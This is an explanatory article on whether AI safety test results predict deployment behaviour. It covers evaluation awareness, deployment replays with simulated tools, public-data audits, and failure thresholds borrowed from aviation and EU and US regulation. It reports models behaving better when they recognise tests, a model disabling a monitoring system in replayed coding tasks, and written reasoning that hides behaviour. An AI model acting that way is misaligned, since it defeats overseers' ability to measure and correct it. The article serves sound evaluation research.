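Test results apply to deployment only if the model behaves the same way when it is tested. A language model may notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Suppose a model recognises 99.5% of tests and never fails the ones it recognises. If it passes 29,956 tests, only about 150 of them are evidence of how it behaves in deployment. At 95% confidence, those 150 support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 50, instead of the 1 in 10,000 that all 29,956 would support if the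 model recognised none of them.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests. It seemed to recognise most of the conventional tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. Williams and colleagues also measured how often GPT-5.2 mentioned, in its reasoning during a conversation, that its alignment was being tested. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replays and 26.8% of a set of tests for scheming. A reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that replays scored lower than real use because unexpected tool errors can make a model suspect a test.

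Agents that write software are harder to replay realistically, because they edit files and contact other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judge model that compared a real and a simulated session mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. That rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

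Later results with this method are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from several models, so the 0.76% is not directly comparable. The judge mistook Astra's simulated sessions for real ones 42.6% of the time.

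Astra took seriously misaligned actions, such as disabling a monitoring system, in 34 of these tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 73. Astra still did better when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test. But this excludes only tasks where a model put that awareness into words, and OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its behaviour than that of earlier models. The replay therefore supports the conclusion that Astra misbehaves less than its predecessor more strongly than it supports 34 in 54,218 as an estimate of Astra's rate in real use.

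### What outside auditors can do

Only the company that holds private conversations has access to them, so Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could use the method with public data. They repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat of which of two models would misbehave less were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could therefore get a rough idea of which problems are common, but could not reliably rank similar models.

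The results are worse for behaviours involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports errors about 37 times larger for six such behaviours than for the others. It also gives an average error of only 3.6 for all misaligned behaviours, most of which are among those six, so the two figures can't be the same kind of average. Both figures suggest a need for newer public data that include agents at work.

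### Where one in a billion comes from

Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release requires an acceptable failure rate as well as an accurate forecast. OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% of replies with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with GPT-5.6 Sol. It concluded that the new model still met its safety bar, but did not state a maximum acceptable rate with the forecast.

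Aviation has a public limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour on the probability of a failure that could destroy an aircraft. Regulators derived this limit from the accident record. Serious accidents had occurred about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. The regulators therefore allowed all systems together one such accident per ten million hours, and divided this equally among an assumed hundred ways systems could fail catastrophically.

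The threshold thus combines a judgment about how many accidents are acceptable with a rough assumption about the number of possible failures. Butler and Finelli showed that testing alone would take far too long to demonstrate that software meets the threshold. Levy and Perl explain that the aviation software standard DO-178 instead requires a development process in which every step can be traced and checked.

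### A public threshold for neural networks

Levy and Perl propose certifying AI systems against a public threshold. An authority would first set the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of input conditions that the certificate must cover. They compare this to setting a speed limit, which also means accepting some accidents in exchange for mobility. The developer would then use the statistical tools RoMA and gRoMA to calculate an upper bound on the failure probability, and the system would pass if the bound did not exceed the threshold. The tools need only the network's outputs, so an independent body could repeat the test. It would have to do so whenever the system or its range of uses changed.

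Their example is an emergency braking system that has to recognise pedestrians despite glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. Each condition gets a share of the total permitted risk:

Σ (share of use with condition i) × (failure probability under condition i) ≤ acceptable failure probability.

An operational profile gives the share of use in which each condition occurs. Suppose glare is present 1% of the time, lens scratches 0.1% of the time and sensor noise always. If, when present, they cause failures with probabilities of 3 × 10⁻⁸, 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ respectively, each contributes 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to the overall failure probability. The total of 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ meets a limit of one in a billion. If scratched lenses turn out to be ten times as common, the total rises to 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ and the system exceeds the limit, even though the network has not changed.

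So the certificate is only as reliable as the authority's description of the conditions. If the authority leaves out fog, a car that fails in fog can pass. Levy and Perl acknowledge that if the range is badly chosen, certification could show compliance with a flawed measure instead of actual safety. They propose a monitor that brings the car to a safe state when conditions leave the certified range, but the monitor would have to recognise those conditions reliably.

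The certificate also does not cover deliberate attacks. Levy and Perl treat failures as random events, as aviation engineers do with worn parts, so a certified braking system could still fail every time someone puts a sticker designed to fool it on a pedestrian's coat. *RoMA* also assumes that the network's confidence scores follow a normal curve.

gRoMA starts only from pictures that the network classifies correctly, so its measured failure rate excludes pedestrians whom the network misses in unaltered pictures. The braking example also applies aviation's hourly limit to a probability per altered picture. If any single error could cause a crash, a camera that takes ten pictures a second would need a limit per picture 36,000 times lower than the hourly limit. Levy and Perl describe the steps of the example but report no measured failure rate, and they leave a trial on a real system to future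 work.

Most of these weaknesses lie in the tools, and an authority could adopt the public threshold without using those tools. For a limit of 1 failure in 10,000, it could accept a run of 29,956 independent tests, drawn from an agreed operational profile, with no failures. That would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the limit, with no assumption about the network's scores.

### What EU and US rules require

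The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks until the remaining risk is acceptable, and to test against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds. It also requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but it sets no acceptable failure rate and prescribes no statistical method for showing that a system meets one. Levy and Perl cite legal scholars who object that providers largely certify their own compliance. A provider could offer any of the bounds in the earlier sections as evidence, but would first have to justify the threshold and the choice of test inputs.

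In the United States, the main general guidance is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, under which each organisation defines how much risk it will tolerate. A 2023 executive order required safety tests from leading AI developers, but the government revoked it in 2025, and Congress has passed no general AI safety law. Federal rules therefore leave the acceptable failure rate and the test inputs to the developer, except in sectors with their own safety regulators, such as aviation.
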